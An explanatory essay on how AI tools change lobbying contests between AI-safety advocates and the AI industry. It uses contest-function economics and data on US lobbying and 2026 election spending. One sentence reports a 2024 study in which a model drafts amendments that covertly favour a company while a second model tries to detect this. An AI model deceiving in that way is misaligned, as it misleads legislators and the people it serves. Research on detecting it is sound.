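# When AI safety advocates and the AI industry both automate their lobbying

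## Who lobbies on AI and what automating that work means

Lobbying is organised work to influence what lawmakers and officials decide. In the United States, a good deal of it now concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems. State legislatures are one place where AI safety advocates and the AI industry lobby against each other. Suppose one coalition backs a state bill that would make frontier developers report dangerous incidents and pay penalties if they fail to, and a richer coalition opposes it. Both subscribe to the same AI tools, and soon each is reading more bills, drafting more amendments and sending more letters than its staff could manage before. People deciding whether to fund or join the poorer coalition need to know whether this makes its bill any more likely to pass.

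New York had a similar fight over the RAISE Act, its law on frontier AI. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to weaken the reporting requirements and penalties before the bill became law. Leading the Future, a political group with industry backing, supported the weaker version. It still spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had pushed for the stronger version and was running for Congress, and Bores lost. Counting bills passed would make the RAISE Act a win for its backers, but much of the fight was over how strict the law would be. Anyone estimating a side's chance of winning therefore has to specify whether they mean winning on a bill's passage or on its strictness.

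### The two camps

Safety advocates are the groups and donors that lobby for binding rules to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. They generally expect AI to bring large benefits, but they do not expect companies' voluntary safeguards to prevent the worst dangers. Their main electoral organisation is Public First Action, a bipartisan nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) lists three political committees with ties to it, of which one supports Republicans, one supports Democrats and one supports both. Its co-founder Brad Carson, a former congressman, had earlier helped found Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that promises in its mission statement, *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, rules that protect the public and still foster innovation.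 Public First Action has fought preemption, in which a national law or order overrides state laws, but Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Washington produced a comprehensive law.

Industry opponents are the companies, investors and accelerationist groups that lobby against such rules. Accelerationists hold that AI development should go faster and that governments should regulate it less. Industry opponents cite jobs, economic growth and the rivalry with China, and they object to each state setting its own rules. Leading the Future is their counterpart to Public First Action. It runs a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. Fortune (2025) named OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among its backers. Its launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading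 the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), gives its mission as keeping the United States the global leader in AI. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that its leaders say they want one national framework that creates American jobs and protects users and families. The Alliance for the Future (AFTF), an accelerationist group, praised President Trump's national AI framework for guarding against "real harms, not speculative or imaginary ones", a phrase many safety advocates would take as criticism of them.

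Both camps accept some regulation and want to protect children online. They disagree mainly about preemption and how heavy developers' duties should be. AI companies are divided too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given Public First Action money for public education, and Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI and Google have also donated. A company therefore counts as an industry opponent only to the extent that it lobbies against binding rules. The industry camp seems to have more money. By mid-2026, Leading the Future had reported raising more than Public First Action, and AI companies also pay their own lobbyists. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that spending on these lobbyists spiked in the third quarter of 2026, though not all of it may have been aimed against regulation.

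### Four kinds of lobbying work

Lobbying starts with monitoring and analysis. Somebody has to notice that a bill exists, read it and work out whom it would affect, and language models do this quickly and cheaply. The start-up Fed10 advertises agents that read every bill in Congress and all fifty state legislatures, flag those that threaten a client and draft an amendment. This is the vendor's claim, reported in a promotional profile, YesPress' *Fed10 Turned Lobbying Into Software* (2026), but current models can do all of these tasks.

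Inside lobbying is direct contact with officials and their staff, including giving them analysis and draft text. AI can supply the text. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico reporting that congressional staffers and outside groups already draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT. The House lawyers who check these drafts reportedly spend longer repairing them than they would need to write the bills from scratch. Getting a meeting still depends on whom the lobbyist knows.

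Outside lobbying applies pressure through the public, using letters, comments on proposed regulations, petitions, media coverage and advertising. AI can write any number of letters, each in different words, which makes astroturfing (passing off organised messages as spontaneous public opinion) cheaper. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, whereas earlier work in a similar setting had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so two coalitions get equal help only if they use comparable models.

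Election spending helps elect friendly candidates and defeat unfriendly ones. AI can write and test the advertisements, but donors still have to provide the money, and the money is less effective than its size suggests. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of what crypto and AI super PACs spent in competitive races in the November 2026 midterms went to candidates who lost.

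### Where the idea came from

*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023), by the legal-informatics researcher John Nay, describes one of the early experiments in automated lobbying. Nay paired bills from the US Congress with public companies. He gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a language model then two months old, each bill's title, subjects and summary, along with the company's name and the business description from its annual filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The prompt told the model to act as a lobbyist and say whether the bill could affect the company, answering yes or no, explaining its reasoning and stating its confidence as a number up to 100. When the model answered yes, a second prompt told it to write a letter to the bill's sponsor asking for changes.

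Most bills do not matter to most companies, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right on 70.9% of the 485 pairs in the test. The model was right on 75.1%, or about 20 more pairs. OpenAI's previous model, text-davinci-002, was right on 52.2%. The newer model was more accurate when it stated high confidence. It was right on 79% of the 433 pairs where it put its confidence above 90, which implies that it was right on fewer than half of the other 52.

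The letters are more instructive than the scores. One was written for Alkermes, a drug company, about a bill to let Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, negotiate drug prices. The model's first letter warmly supported the bill. Nay then added to the prompt that the company seeks profit and generally does not want regulation, that the proposed changes should serve its profits, and that the letter should give broader reasons for them. The next letter still supported the bill but added a request that the negotiators take account of research, manufacturing and marketing costs. So the model could write a passable letter, but a person had to spell out what the client wanted. Nay did not test whether either letter would sway anyone, and wrote that AI could not then do anywhere near most of a lobbyist's job.

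These figures are worthless as evidence about the tools of 2026, because the models are long obsolete. Nay emphasised the jump of 23 percentage points between one model and the next, which has proved the right emphasis. *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying*, from 2024, criticised Nay's dataset as very small and built one of 4,439 bill-company pairs to test deception. In that test, one model drafts amendments that secretly benefit a company, and a second model tries to catch it.

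In the same month as Nay's paper, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders published a forecast, *AI and Political Lobbying* (Schneier on Security). They learned of Nay's experiment only after writing it. They worried more about targeting than about automated comments, 1,001 of which a Harvard undergraduate had already sent to a government consultation as a test in 2019. Experienced lobbyists know which legislator to approach and when, but they are scarce and expensive, and firms tend to stay within one state because law and procedure differ so much between states. If AI could supply that knowledge, one firm might try to place language in every bill moving through Congress, or even across all the state legislatures.

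A second essay, Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, describes a system for automating lobbying. One component would generate small amendments whose effects readers are unlikely to notice. A second would estimate what each amendment is worth to the client. A third would model the network of legislators, donors and interest groups and plan how to get the best amendments passed. The essay draws on work by the political scientist Amy McKay, who studied 564 amendments to the Obama administration's health care bill and found that lobby groups' contributions to particular senators raised an amendment's chance of passing. It calls the full system theoretical but plausible. If Fed10's description of itself is accurate, part of the monitoring and drafting is already on sale.

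Early writers disagreed about who would benefit from automated lobbying. Nay thought that cheaper lobbying might, at least in some respects, help nonprofits and ordinary citizens more than well-funded organisations, though he granted that campaign donations arguably matter more than anything a language model writes. Schneier and Sanders expected the opposite on balance, because the system they imagined could supply neither money nor access to legislators, and those who already had both would get the most out of it. Which view is right depends on what had been holding the poorer side back, since AI can do the work of analysts and drafters but can't provide friends in the legislature or cash for campaigns.

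### The symmetry argument

A third possibility is that nobody gains. Two Brookings scholars, Bridget Dooling and Mark Febrizio, warned in April 2023 of an "arms race" in which people who comment on regulations automate their writing and agencies automate their reading. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024) quotes their judgement that the effort is a waste if the comments neither represent the public nor contain anything new. The symmetry argument is similar, but with two rival lobbies in place of the commenters and the agency. It concerns symmetric automation, in which AI multiplies both sides' lobbying output by the same factor.

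1. A side's chance of winning rises with its own lobbying effort and falls with its opponent's. (Empirical.)
2. Only the ratio of the two efforts matters, so that 10 units against 100 give the same odds as 50 against 500. (Empirical.)
3. AI multiplies the effort that each side gets from its budget. (Empirical.)
4. The multiplier is the same for both sides. (Empirical.)
5. Multiplying both efforts by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. (Arithmetic.)
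6. Therefore AI leaves each side's chance of winning where it was. (Conclusion.)

If the conclusion is right, neither side gains a relative edge, meaning a change in its chance of winning, however much its output grows. Safety advocates should find this as comforting as it is disappointing, since the richer side gains no edge either. Nay's hope and Schneier and Sanders's fear both bear on premise 4, from opposite directions.

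The six lines do not show what will happen to human governance work. If AI multiplies what each employee produces, an eleventh employee adds a tenth to the output of a team of ten whatever the multiplier is, and the marginal value of hiring (how much one more unit of work adds to the chance of success) stays the same. If AI replaces staff, so that output depends on the software budget, the eleventh employee adds next to nothing.

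A reader who wants to know how far the argument holds has to estimate these quantities:

| Quantity | What it measures | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Resource ratio | How much more money and staff one side has | The starting odds |
| Decisiveness | How strongly an advantage in effort turns into an advantage in outcome | Premise 1 |
| Productivity multiplier, one for each side | How many times more lobbying output a side gets from the same budget once it uses AI | Premises 3 and 4 |
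| Saturation | The point at which an office or audience can take in no more | Premise 2 |
| Advantage of a better case | How much further the same effort goes with evidence or public support behind it | Premise 2 |
| Need for human input | How much of the work AI cannot supply, such as access and trust | Premises 3 and 4 |

Decisiveness is an exponent in a contest function, a formula that turns the two sides' efforts into each side's chance of winning. Even the resource ratio is hard to observe, because groups in both camps use nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises Public First Action for passing money from undisclosed donors to super PACs.

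Suppose the coalition has 10 units of effort against 100. If AI multiplies the poorer side's effort by five and the richer side's by only two and a half, perhaps because the richer side already had people doing the work well, the gap shrinks from ten to one to five to one. Saturation could help either side. An office that gives each side the same short hearing ignores the richer side's extra effort, while an office that reads whatever is on top of the pile may never reach the poorer side's letter. Having the better case is the easiest of the six to misjudge. Evidence and public support help a side with or without AI, so they are already part of the starting odds. Automation adds to that advantage only if AI makes them count for more, for instance because a busy staffer can now check a claim that would once have gone unexamined.

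## What happens to a contest when both sides automate

The symmetry argument depends on a formula from Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (2008), a reprint of a 1980 chapter. Rent-seeking is spending money to win a favour from the government, such as a licence or a subsidy, instead of producing something to sell. Most of the papers collected alongside Tullock's assumed that competitors would together spend as much as the favour was worth, but Tullock argued that they need not. Calculating their spending requires a contest function.

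In the simplest version the contest is a raffle, and each side's chance is its share of the tickets. The general version, with terms added for AI, is:

p = (kS·xS)^r / ((kS·xS)^r + (kI·xI)^r)

Here p is the safety advocates' chance of winning, and 1 − p is the industry's. The budgets are xS and xI, the productivity multipliers are kS and kI, and r is decisiveness. A side's effort, the lobbying it actually produces, is its budget times its multiplier. Tullock's formula had no multipliers. The k's are the effectiveness coefficients that Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, mentions adding as a straightforward generalisation.

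Suppose, using invented figures, that the safety budget is 10 units, the industry budget is 50 and r is 1. Without AI, the safety advocates' chance of winning is 10/(10 + 50), or 16.7%. If AI multiplies both sides' output by five, it is 50/(50 + 250), which is still 16.7%. The fives cancel for any value of r, even if officials favour one side. If an office gave the safety advocates' work double weight, their chance would be 28.6% both before and after automation.

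This cancelling is an assumption, not a finding from observing lobbyists. Luis Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* (2007) lists it as a separate assumption, under which each side's chance of winning does not depend on whether investments are measured in dollars or euros. That is reasonable for money, but Corchón adds that the meaning is less clear when effort consists of attention or the quality of work, and much lobbying consists of both. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions* (2012), suggest that the formula is popular largely because this property makes the mathematics convenient. So premise 2 of the symmetry argument, that only the ratio of efforts matters, needs its own support.

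### Why both sides adopt

If the formula holds, neither side gains when both automate, but a side that doesn't automate when the other does loses heavily. The table shows the four possibilities, with a multiplier of five for each side that uses AI. The last column shows how much a small increase in the safety advocates' budget would change their chance of winning, per unit added.

| Who automates | Safety effort | Industry effort | Safety advocates' chance | Value of one more unit of safety budget |
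|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 50 | 16.7% | 1.39 points |
| Industry only | 10 | 250 | 3.8% | 0.37 points |
| Safety only | 50 | 50 | 50% | 2.50 points |
| Both | 50 | 250 | 16.7% | 1.39 points |

Automating raises the safety advocates' chance of winning by 33.3 percentage points if industry has not automated, and by 12.8 if it has. Industry gains 12.8 points if the advocates have not automated, and 33.3 if they have. Each side should therefore buy the tools whatever the other does, provided that a 12.8-point gain is worth more to it than the tools cost. Both then pay for the tools, and the odds are the same as before. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had held back.

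When both sides automate, together they lose only the money spent on the tools and the time spent learning them. If a safety group refused on principle to use AI companies' products while its opponents automated, it would lose more than three quarters of its chance of winning, and it would need a budget of 50 instead of 10 to recover it. A group that is only late to adopt the tools loses just as much if the vote happens before it catches up.

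So AI can be worth buying even when it gives no relative edge, because a side that doesn't adopt it usually falls behind. Only the ratio of the two multipliers matters, so to reach even odds from 10 against 50, the safety advocates would need a multiplier five times industry's.

### What another dollar or hour is worth

A donor cares less about the odds than about how far a donation moves them. Differentiating the contest function with respect to the safety budget gives this marginal value:

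r·p·(1 − p)/xS

With r = 1, p = 1/6 and a budget of 10, the result is 0.0139, or 1.39 percentage points per unit. The multipliers affect this result only through p, so if equal automation doesn't change p, it doesn't change the value of a dollar either. Each dollar buys five times as much lobbying, but each piece of lobbying changes p by a fifth as much.

One more unit gains industry only 0.28 points, because it already has five times as many units as the safety side. Industry therefore needs five more units to offset one more safety unit. Giving to the poorer side does have this advantage, but it had the same advantage before AI.

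An hour of work done without AI falls to a fifth of its former value once both sides automate. It still produces one unit of lobbying, but the total has grown from 60 units to 300, so the hour adds 0.28 points instead of 1.39. Someone who writes briefs by hand loses most of their influence, even though their side's chances have not changed. They regain it if they use the tools as well as everyone else does.

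This arithmetic applies only to hours that produce the same thing as AI does. The formula adds all effort together, so it wrongly counts an hour spent earning a committee chair's trust as equivalent to an hour spent drafting. How much lobbying work is of each kind is an empirical question.

### When the gap in effort decides

Hirshleifer objected that the ratio is only one possible basis for a contest. The outcome might depend instead on the difference between the two efforts. Writing ES and EI for the efforts, and d for how sensitive the outcome is to the gap, Hirshleifer's function is:

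p = 1 / (1 + exp(d·(EI − ES)))

When d = 1, efforts of 1 and 2 give the weaker side a 26.9% chance of winning. Scaling up both efforts by the same factor helps the side already ahead, because the ratio stays the same but the gap widens. At efforts of 3 and 6, the gap is 3 instead of 1, and the weaker side's chance drops to 4.7%.

Hirshleifer's numerical examples use d = 0.04. In the running example, with efforts of 10 against 50, that value gives the safety advocates a 16.8% chance of winning, almost the same as the ratio formula gives. Nobody could tell the two formulas apart from today's efforts alone. But if both sides double their output, the safety advocates' chance falls to 3.9%, and if both multiply it by five, it falls to 0.03%.

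Corchón objects that functions of this kind give different chances when spending is recorded in cents instead of dollars. Adjusting d whenever the units change answers this objection. The adjustment does not restore neutrality, because AI increases the actual number of letters and briefs, while a change of units leaves that number the same.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to fit battles where both sides have full information and nowhere to hide, and the difference formula to fit those where information is poor, the weaker side has refuges and the winner gets tired or distracted. He thought similar reasoning applied to political campaigns and rent-seeking, but he offered no data on either. For lobbying, the difference formula looks realistic in one respect, which is that a side that makes no effort keeps some chance of winning, whereas under the ratio formula it loses for certain.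 Bills do sometimes pass because a legislator cares about them, with no lobby behind them. With d = 0.04, safety advocates who did nothing against 50 units would still win 11.9% of the time, so their 10 units would add only about 5 percentage points.

The figure of 0.03% is less plausible, because it is right only if the two-hundredth extra letter influences an official as much as the first, and officials stop reading long before the two-hundredth.

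### When output saturates

Suppose an office gives each side the same short hearing, so that it notices at most 100 units of lobbying from each. A fivefold gain takes the safety advocates from 10 units to 50 and industry from 50 to 250, but only 100 of industry's units count. The safety advocates' chance rises to 50/150, or 33%. At a tenfold gain both sides reach the limit and the chance is 50%. A larger gain, such as twentyfold, leaves it at 50%.

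This is the most hopeful case for the poorer side, but it applies only if each side has a separate ceiling. If the office has one inbox for both sides and reads 100 units picked at random from the 300 that arrive, a sixth of what it reads still comes from the safety advocates, and their chance remains about 16.7%.

Saturation also means that safety advocates can have good odds even when more funding would not improve them. At a fivefold gain, another unit of safety budget adds 2.22 points to their odds, more than before AI, because industry can no longer respond with more volume. At a twentyfold gain, another unit adds nothing, and the advocates could halve their budget and still have 50% odds.

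### When AI changes decisiveness

Jia and colleagues describe the exponent r as a measure of how little noise there is in a contest. When r is near zero, the outcome is a lottery in which effort barely matters. As r grows very large, the side that puts in more effort is certain to win, however small its lead. If automation multiplies both sides' efforts equally but also changes r, the multipliers cancel and only the change in r affects each side's chance of winning.

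With r = 2, the safety advocates' chance of winning falls from 16.7% to 3.8%, the same as if only industry had automated. With r = 0.5, it rises to 30.9%. The poorer side does better when r is lower because lobbying then has less effect on the outcome.

AI could raise or lower r. It would raise r if legislative staff used it to compare every submission and so responded more reliably to whichever side had done more work. But staff might also stop counting letters once they know that a thousand of them take almost no effort to produce, and that would lower r. Evidence about how decisive lobbying was before AI gives a starting value for r but doesn't show which way AI would move it.

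In both examples, another unit of safety budget adds less than the original 1.39 points. It adds 0.74 points with r = 2, because the safety advocates are too far behind for a little more money to help much, and 1.07 points with r = 0.5, because money has less effect for everybody.

### When budgets respond to the prize

So far the budgets have been fixed at 10 and 50, but real donors may give more when a contest is close and less when it looks hopeless. Economists allow for this by assigning each side a prize, which is the value to that side of a guaranteed win, measured in the same units as its budget. Each side then spends until the extra chance of winning from one more unit is worth only that unit. The two budgets form a Nash equilibrium when neither side can do better by changing only its own spending.

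In Corchón's solution for r = 1, prizes of 72 for the safety advocates and 360 for industry lead them to spend 10 and 50. At that point, another unit of spending adds 1.39 percentage points to the advocates' chance of winning, and 1.39% of 72 is one unit, so they gain nothing by spending more. If AI then cuts the cost of producing lobbying to a fifth for both sides, they still spend 10 and 50, and the advocates' chance of winning stays at 16.7%, but officials receive 300 units of lobbying instead of 60.

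When only one side automates, budgets change as well as the odds, because in this model both sides spend more when the contest is closer. If only industry automates, the safety advocates cut their spending from 10 to 2.7 because their prospects are poor, and industry cuts its own from 50 to 13.3 because it can win with less. If only the safety advocates automate, the contest becomes even, and their spending rises to 18 and industry's to 90.

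Equal cost cuts still cancel out if each unit of lobbying costs more than the last. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) makes this assumption about effort, in a model that includes a term for swimmers drafting behind one another. Unequal cuts matter less under this assumption. A fivefold cost advantage multiplies a side's odds by only the square root of five, about 2.2. If only industry automated, the safety advocates' chance of winning would fall from 16.7% to 8.2%, rather than the 3.8% it would reach if every unit cost the same.

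Cheaper lobbying also doesn't change the share of the prize's value that the two sides spend. According to a formula in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026), two equal sides in a contest with r = 1 together spend half of the prize's value, however productive they are. With r = 0.5, they would spend a quarter.

The result breaks down when r is large. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) points to parts of Tullock's own tables where the contestants' calculated spending adds up to more than the prize is worth. The running example has a similar problem at r = 2. The calculation would have the safety advocates spend 5.3 units on a chance of winning worth 2.8, so they would do better to stay out. Industry could then cut its spending to almost nothing, but that would tempt the advocates back in, so no pair of budgets is stable.

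Under Hirshleifer's function, the weaker side may give up. In his example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side spends 65.8 units, and the other spends nothing and keeps a 6.7% chance of winning. Ewerhart and Sun find in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that unless noise is low, at most one player is active, however many there are. Cheaper effort has the same effect in this model as less noise. When both sides value the prize at 100, neither lobbies under Hirshleifer's figures, because the first unit of effort is worth no more than it costs. If AI cut that cost to a fifth, each side would have a reason to start. Automation could therefore bring lobbying to minor bills that nobody previously thought worth lobbying on.

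How well this describes safety advocates depends on what limits their budget. The prize of 72 is what winning is worth to whoever pays for the lobbying, not what preventing a disaster would be worth to the world. Each member of a coalition would prefer that somebody else paid. Corchón's analysis of groups implies that when every unit of effort costs the same, only the member who values winning most keeps paying. Even that member may have no more to give. A donor who valued a win at 7,200 but had only 10 units would spend all 10 whatever the industry did, so the fixed-budget figures would apply. Another unit would then be worth a hundred times its cost to that donor.

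### Models that include AI

Economists and computer scientists have begun to add AI to models of this kind. *AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) models many identical agents who profit from other people's ignorance. AI makes the environment more transparent each period, which shrinks those profits. But it also gives the agents new ways to reduce transparency, such as fake expert reports and poisoned training data. The model reaches a steady state only when the two effects balance, which happens when the amount of rent-seeking equals the rate at which AI improves transparency divided by the damage each unit of rent-seeking does to it.

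Oddly, this means that in the model's equation, the faster AI improves transparency, the more rent-seeking there is in the steady state. Zhang and Zhang suggest in their discussion that strong transparency gains may instead reduce it. The equation deserves more weight than the discussion, but both concern only the total amount of manipulation. The agents are identical and do not oppose one another, so the model has no richer or poorer side and cannot show who gains an edge.

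Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, generalise Tullock's contest to people competing for an online audience. They first treat AI as a separate rival whose output depends on how much human work it can learn from. They then let each creator choose between making something and having AI make it for free. They conclude that human and AI content can coexist in a stable equilibrium. Unlike in the table above, universal adoption is not inevitable, because the creators who choose AI split the audience among themselves and add nothing for AI to learn from. The results differ because their model assumes that AI replaces a creator's own effort, while the lobbying example assumes that AI multiplies it. A lobby that used AI instead of its experts would be closer to their model than to the table.

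*Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) comes closest to describing a mechanism that could upset the symmetry argument. In its model, contestants divide their effort between creative work, which is more productive for those with real expertise, and mechanical work, which AI makes more productive for everyone. The judge sees only the overall result. While AI is weak, better results indicate more able contestants. Once AI is strong enough, everyone relies on mechanical work, and the judge can no longer tell from the results who is more able.

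Qiu and colleagues write about hiring, but a legislative office choosing whose analysis to trust has a similar problem. In the earlier example, the office gives the safety advocates' work double weight because it is better, which gives them a 28.6% chance of winning. If AI makes both sides' briefs look equally competent and the office drops the extra weight, that chance falls to 16.7%, even though both sides adopted the same tools and gained the same multiplier. The evidence for the collapse itself is thin. Qiu and colleagues tested the model on nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, and found that more able contestants did more creative work and got better results. Those competitions took place before ChatGPT, so the results support only the half of the theory that covers weak AI.

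### Compromise, several issues and third parties

Tullock's contest has one winner, but the fight over New York's RAISE Act ended in a weaker law. Corchón's lobbying example allows for such outcomes by treating p as a position between the two sides' preferred policies rather than a chance of winning. If p is 16.7%, the law is one sixth of the way from what industry wants to what the safety advocates want, and equal automation doesn't change its strictness. The two readings of p are equivalent only if equal increases in strictness are equally valuable. If incident reports are useless without penalties, a law with a sixth of the desired strictness may be worth nothing, while a one-in-six chance of the full law is still worth something. Neither reading covers a trade, such as accepting preemption in return for federal duties on developers.

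The model also covers only one issue. If industry had to spread its 50 units evenly over ten states, the safety advocates could put all 10 of theirs into one state and have a 66.7% chance there, but they would concede the other nine. Equal multipliers would not change that chance. But if AI supplied the local knowledge that Schneier and Sanders had in mind, both sides could fight in more states. The richer side could then afford to contest more of them, or quickly move its money to the one state where its opponents had concentrated theirs.

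The model extends easily to more sides by adding each new group's effort to the denominator. This assumes that when one group drops out, the odds between the others stay the same. Corchón uses a three-team football league to show that those odds can change, because one team may owe its place to results against the team that left. Child-safety groups could have a similar effect on AI bills if their supporters in the legislature would otherwise split unevenly between the two camps.

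Inaction can count as a third party too. Jia and colleagues describe contests that may end in a draw, which can be treated as a win for an extra player whose effort never changes. Suppose safety advocates want a binding federal law, industry wants a federal law that only overrides state laws, and inertia in Congress counts as 60 units of effort. Before AI, the safety advocates get their law 8.3% of the time, industry gets its law 41.7% of the time, and nothing passes half the time. If both sides multiply their output by five while inertia stays at 60, those chances become 13.9%, 69.4% and 16.7%. Both sides are now more likely to get their law, and the ratio between their chances is still one to five. Safety advocates who mainly wanted to preserve state laws would be much worse off.

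## Measuring the money and people on each side

The running example gave industry five times the safety advocates' budget. The simplest count of US federal lobbying comes close to that ratio, with corporations and their trade groups doing 82% of the hiring of AI lobbyists in 2025. But in the 2026 elections, committees that favoured AI regulation spent more than committees that opposed it. Both results depend on which groups are counted on each side, and disclosure reports show a group's spending more clearly than its aims.

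### Federal lobbying

The broadest count of lobbyists comes from Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants AI regulated. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched the disclosure forms that lobbyists file with the House of Representatives for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on at least one of these in 2025, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022. Someone who raised AI once in the year counts the same as someone who worked on nothing else, so the figure is a poor measure of how much lobbying they did.

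Because one lobbyist can have many clients, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Of the 6,110 pairings in 2025, corporations and corporate trade groups accounted for 5,016. Everyone else, including unions, universities and advocacy groups, accounted for 1,094, a ratio of 4.6 to one. The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most lobbyists, with 91, and the 30 clients with the most lobbyists were all corporations or corporate trade groups.

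This ratio does not compare industry opponents with safety advocates, because the forms list the issue but not the position the lobbyist took. The corporate clients include firms in health care, media, finance and defence, many of which probably have no view on rules for frontier developers. Some clients want AI companies restrained. The Recording Industry Association of America, which lobbies to protect copyright, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers spent more on lobbyists than Anthropic did. On the other side, a university that lobbies for research money is not a safety advocate.

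The 1,094 figure combines safety advocates with other non-corporate clients. The Chamber of Commerce, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the Information Technology Industry Council together hired 302 AI lobbyists. To match those five clients alone, safety advocates would have to account for more than a quarter of all non-corporate hiring, which seems unlikely given how many unions, universities and other nonprofits now lobby on AI. So the true ratio in federal lobbying could well be worse for safety advocates than 4.6 to one, although not all of those 302 people were working against binding rules.

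The best-known figure for money has similar problems. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reported that Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. This partly overstates AI lobbying, because a firm that lobbies for a client on tax, defence and AI reports a single sum and doesn't have to say how much was for AI. The search terms were also broad, including "big data" and "robotics". But the total leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists. It also covers copyright owners as well as AI developers.

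Some of the work does not appear on any form. TurbineOne, a defence company, uses the lobbying firm Forbes Tate for advice on how to talk about AI, but Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for it and so discloses no fees. Another example, from Tanglis and O'Grady, is data centre companies trying to influence the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission through its meetings with interested parties. Their search would also miss a lobbyist who writes "energy infrastructure" on the form when the subject is data centres. Federal forms don't cover lobbying in state capitals, where much of the fighting over AI laws takes place.

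Safety advocates' work is also partly hidden. Federal law does not usually count writing policy reports or training officials' staff as lobbying, and philanthropies have paid for a good deal of both. The same exemption covers industry-funded think tanks, so it is hard to say which side is undercounted more.

The industry side has probably grown since these counts. Lobbying firms earned $37.2 million from AI work in the last quarter of 2025, 38% more than a year earlier. At that rate, they would earn about $149 million over a full year. The Project On Government Oversight also found that major AI companies' lobbying spending spiked in the third quarter of 2026.

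### Election money

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups in AI politics, lists its main funders as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together. Those gifts total $75 million. By July, the group's three super PACs had raised $75.8 million in all, according to White's newsletter, Citation Needed.

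The launch figure therefore seems to have included pledges. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff. That gift would have brought the total to $100.8 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026) add in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the super PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and that an aide to another donor, the investor Ron Conway, said Conway regretted giving.

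Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million. Axios reported that Anthropic had contributed $20 million by then, and Gage puts the company's contribution at $40 million by November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PACs in the network, and some of the company's researchers gave as well. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, funds an allied group called You Can Push Back, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street fund another, Dream NYC.

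A third set of committees, which Gage calls AI populists, joined later and spends mainly to defeat candidates with industry support. Guardrails Alliance, funded by AI-industry employees and organisations of teachers and professors, has raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its nonprofit. Tomorrow Together, backed by Democratic Party donors and run in part by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, announced $4 million of spending in October.

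By November 6, 2026, the safety and populist committees together had spent $44.4 million on federal races, and the industry committees had spent $27.9 million. Gage took both numbers from a tracker run by Transformer, a publication on AI politics. The figures cover independent expenditures, meaning money a committee spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign.

In late April, industry led by $8.09 million to $3.34 million, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). By June 22, industry's Leading the Future had spent $26.3 million and the safety side's Public First $18.9 million, according to a separate tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026). Industry still led on that count, so the safety side most likely moved ahead in the summer or autumn.

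Part of the reason is that industry's advantage provoked its opponents. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that Leading the Future's early fundraising had prompted him to start giving to candidates open to regulation. Public First Action's organisers also attributed their $80 million to a backlash. Industry's visible fundraising may therefore have reduced the advantage it was meant to create. In the model where each side spends according to its prospects, the weaker side instead cuts its budget as its opponent gets stronger.

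The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary that Alex Bores lost in June. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, for a total of roughly $23 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found $21.3 million from the two networks in campaign finance records. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives a higher total, which may include spending by allies such as Dream NYC. By Stan's figures, the primary accounted for about a third of what the pro-safety committees spent on federal races during the cycle.

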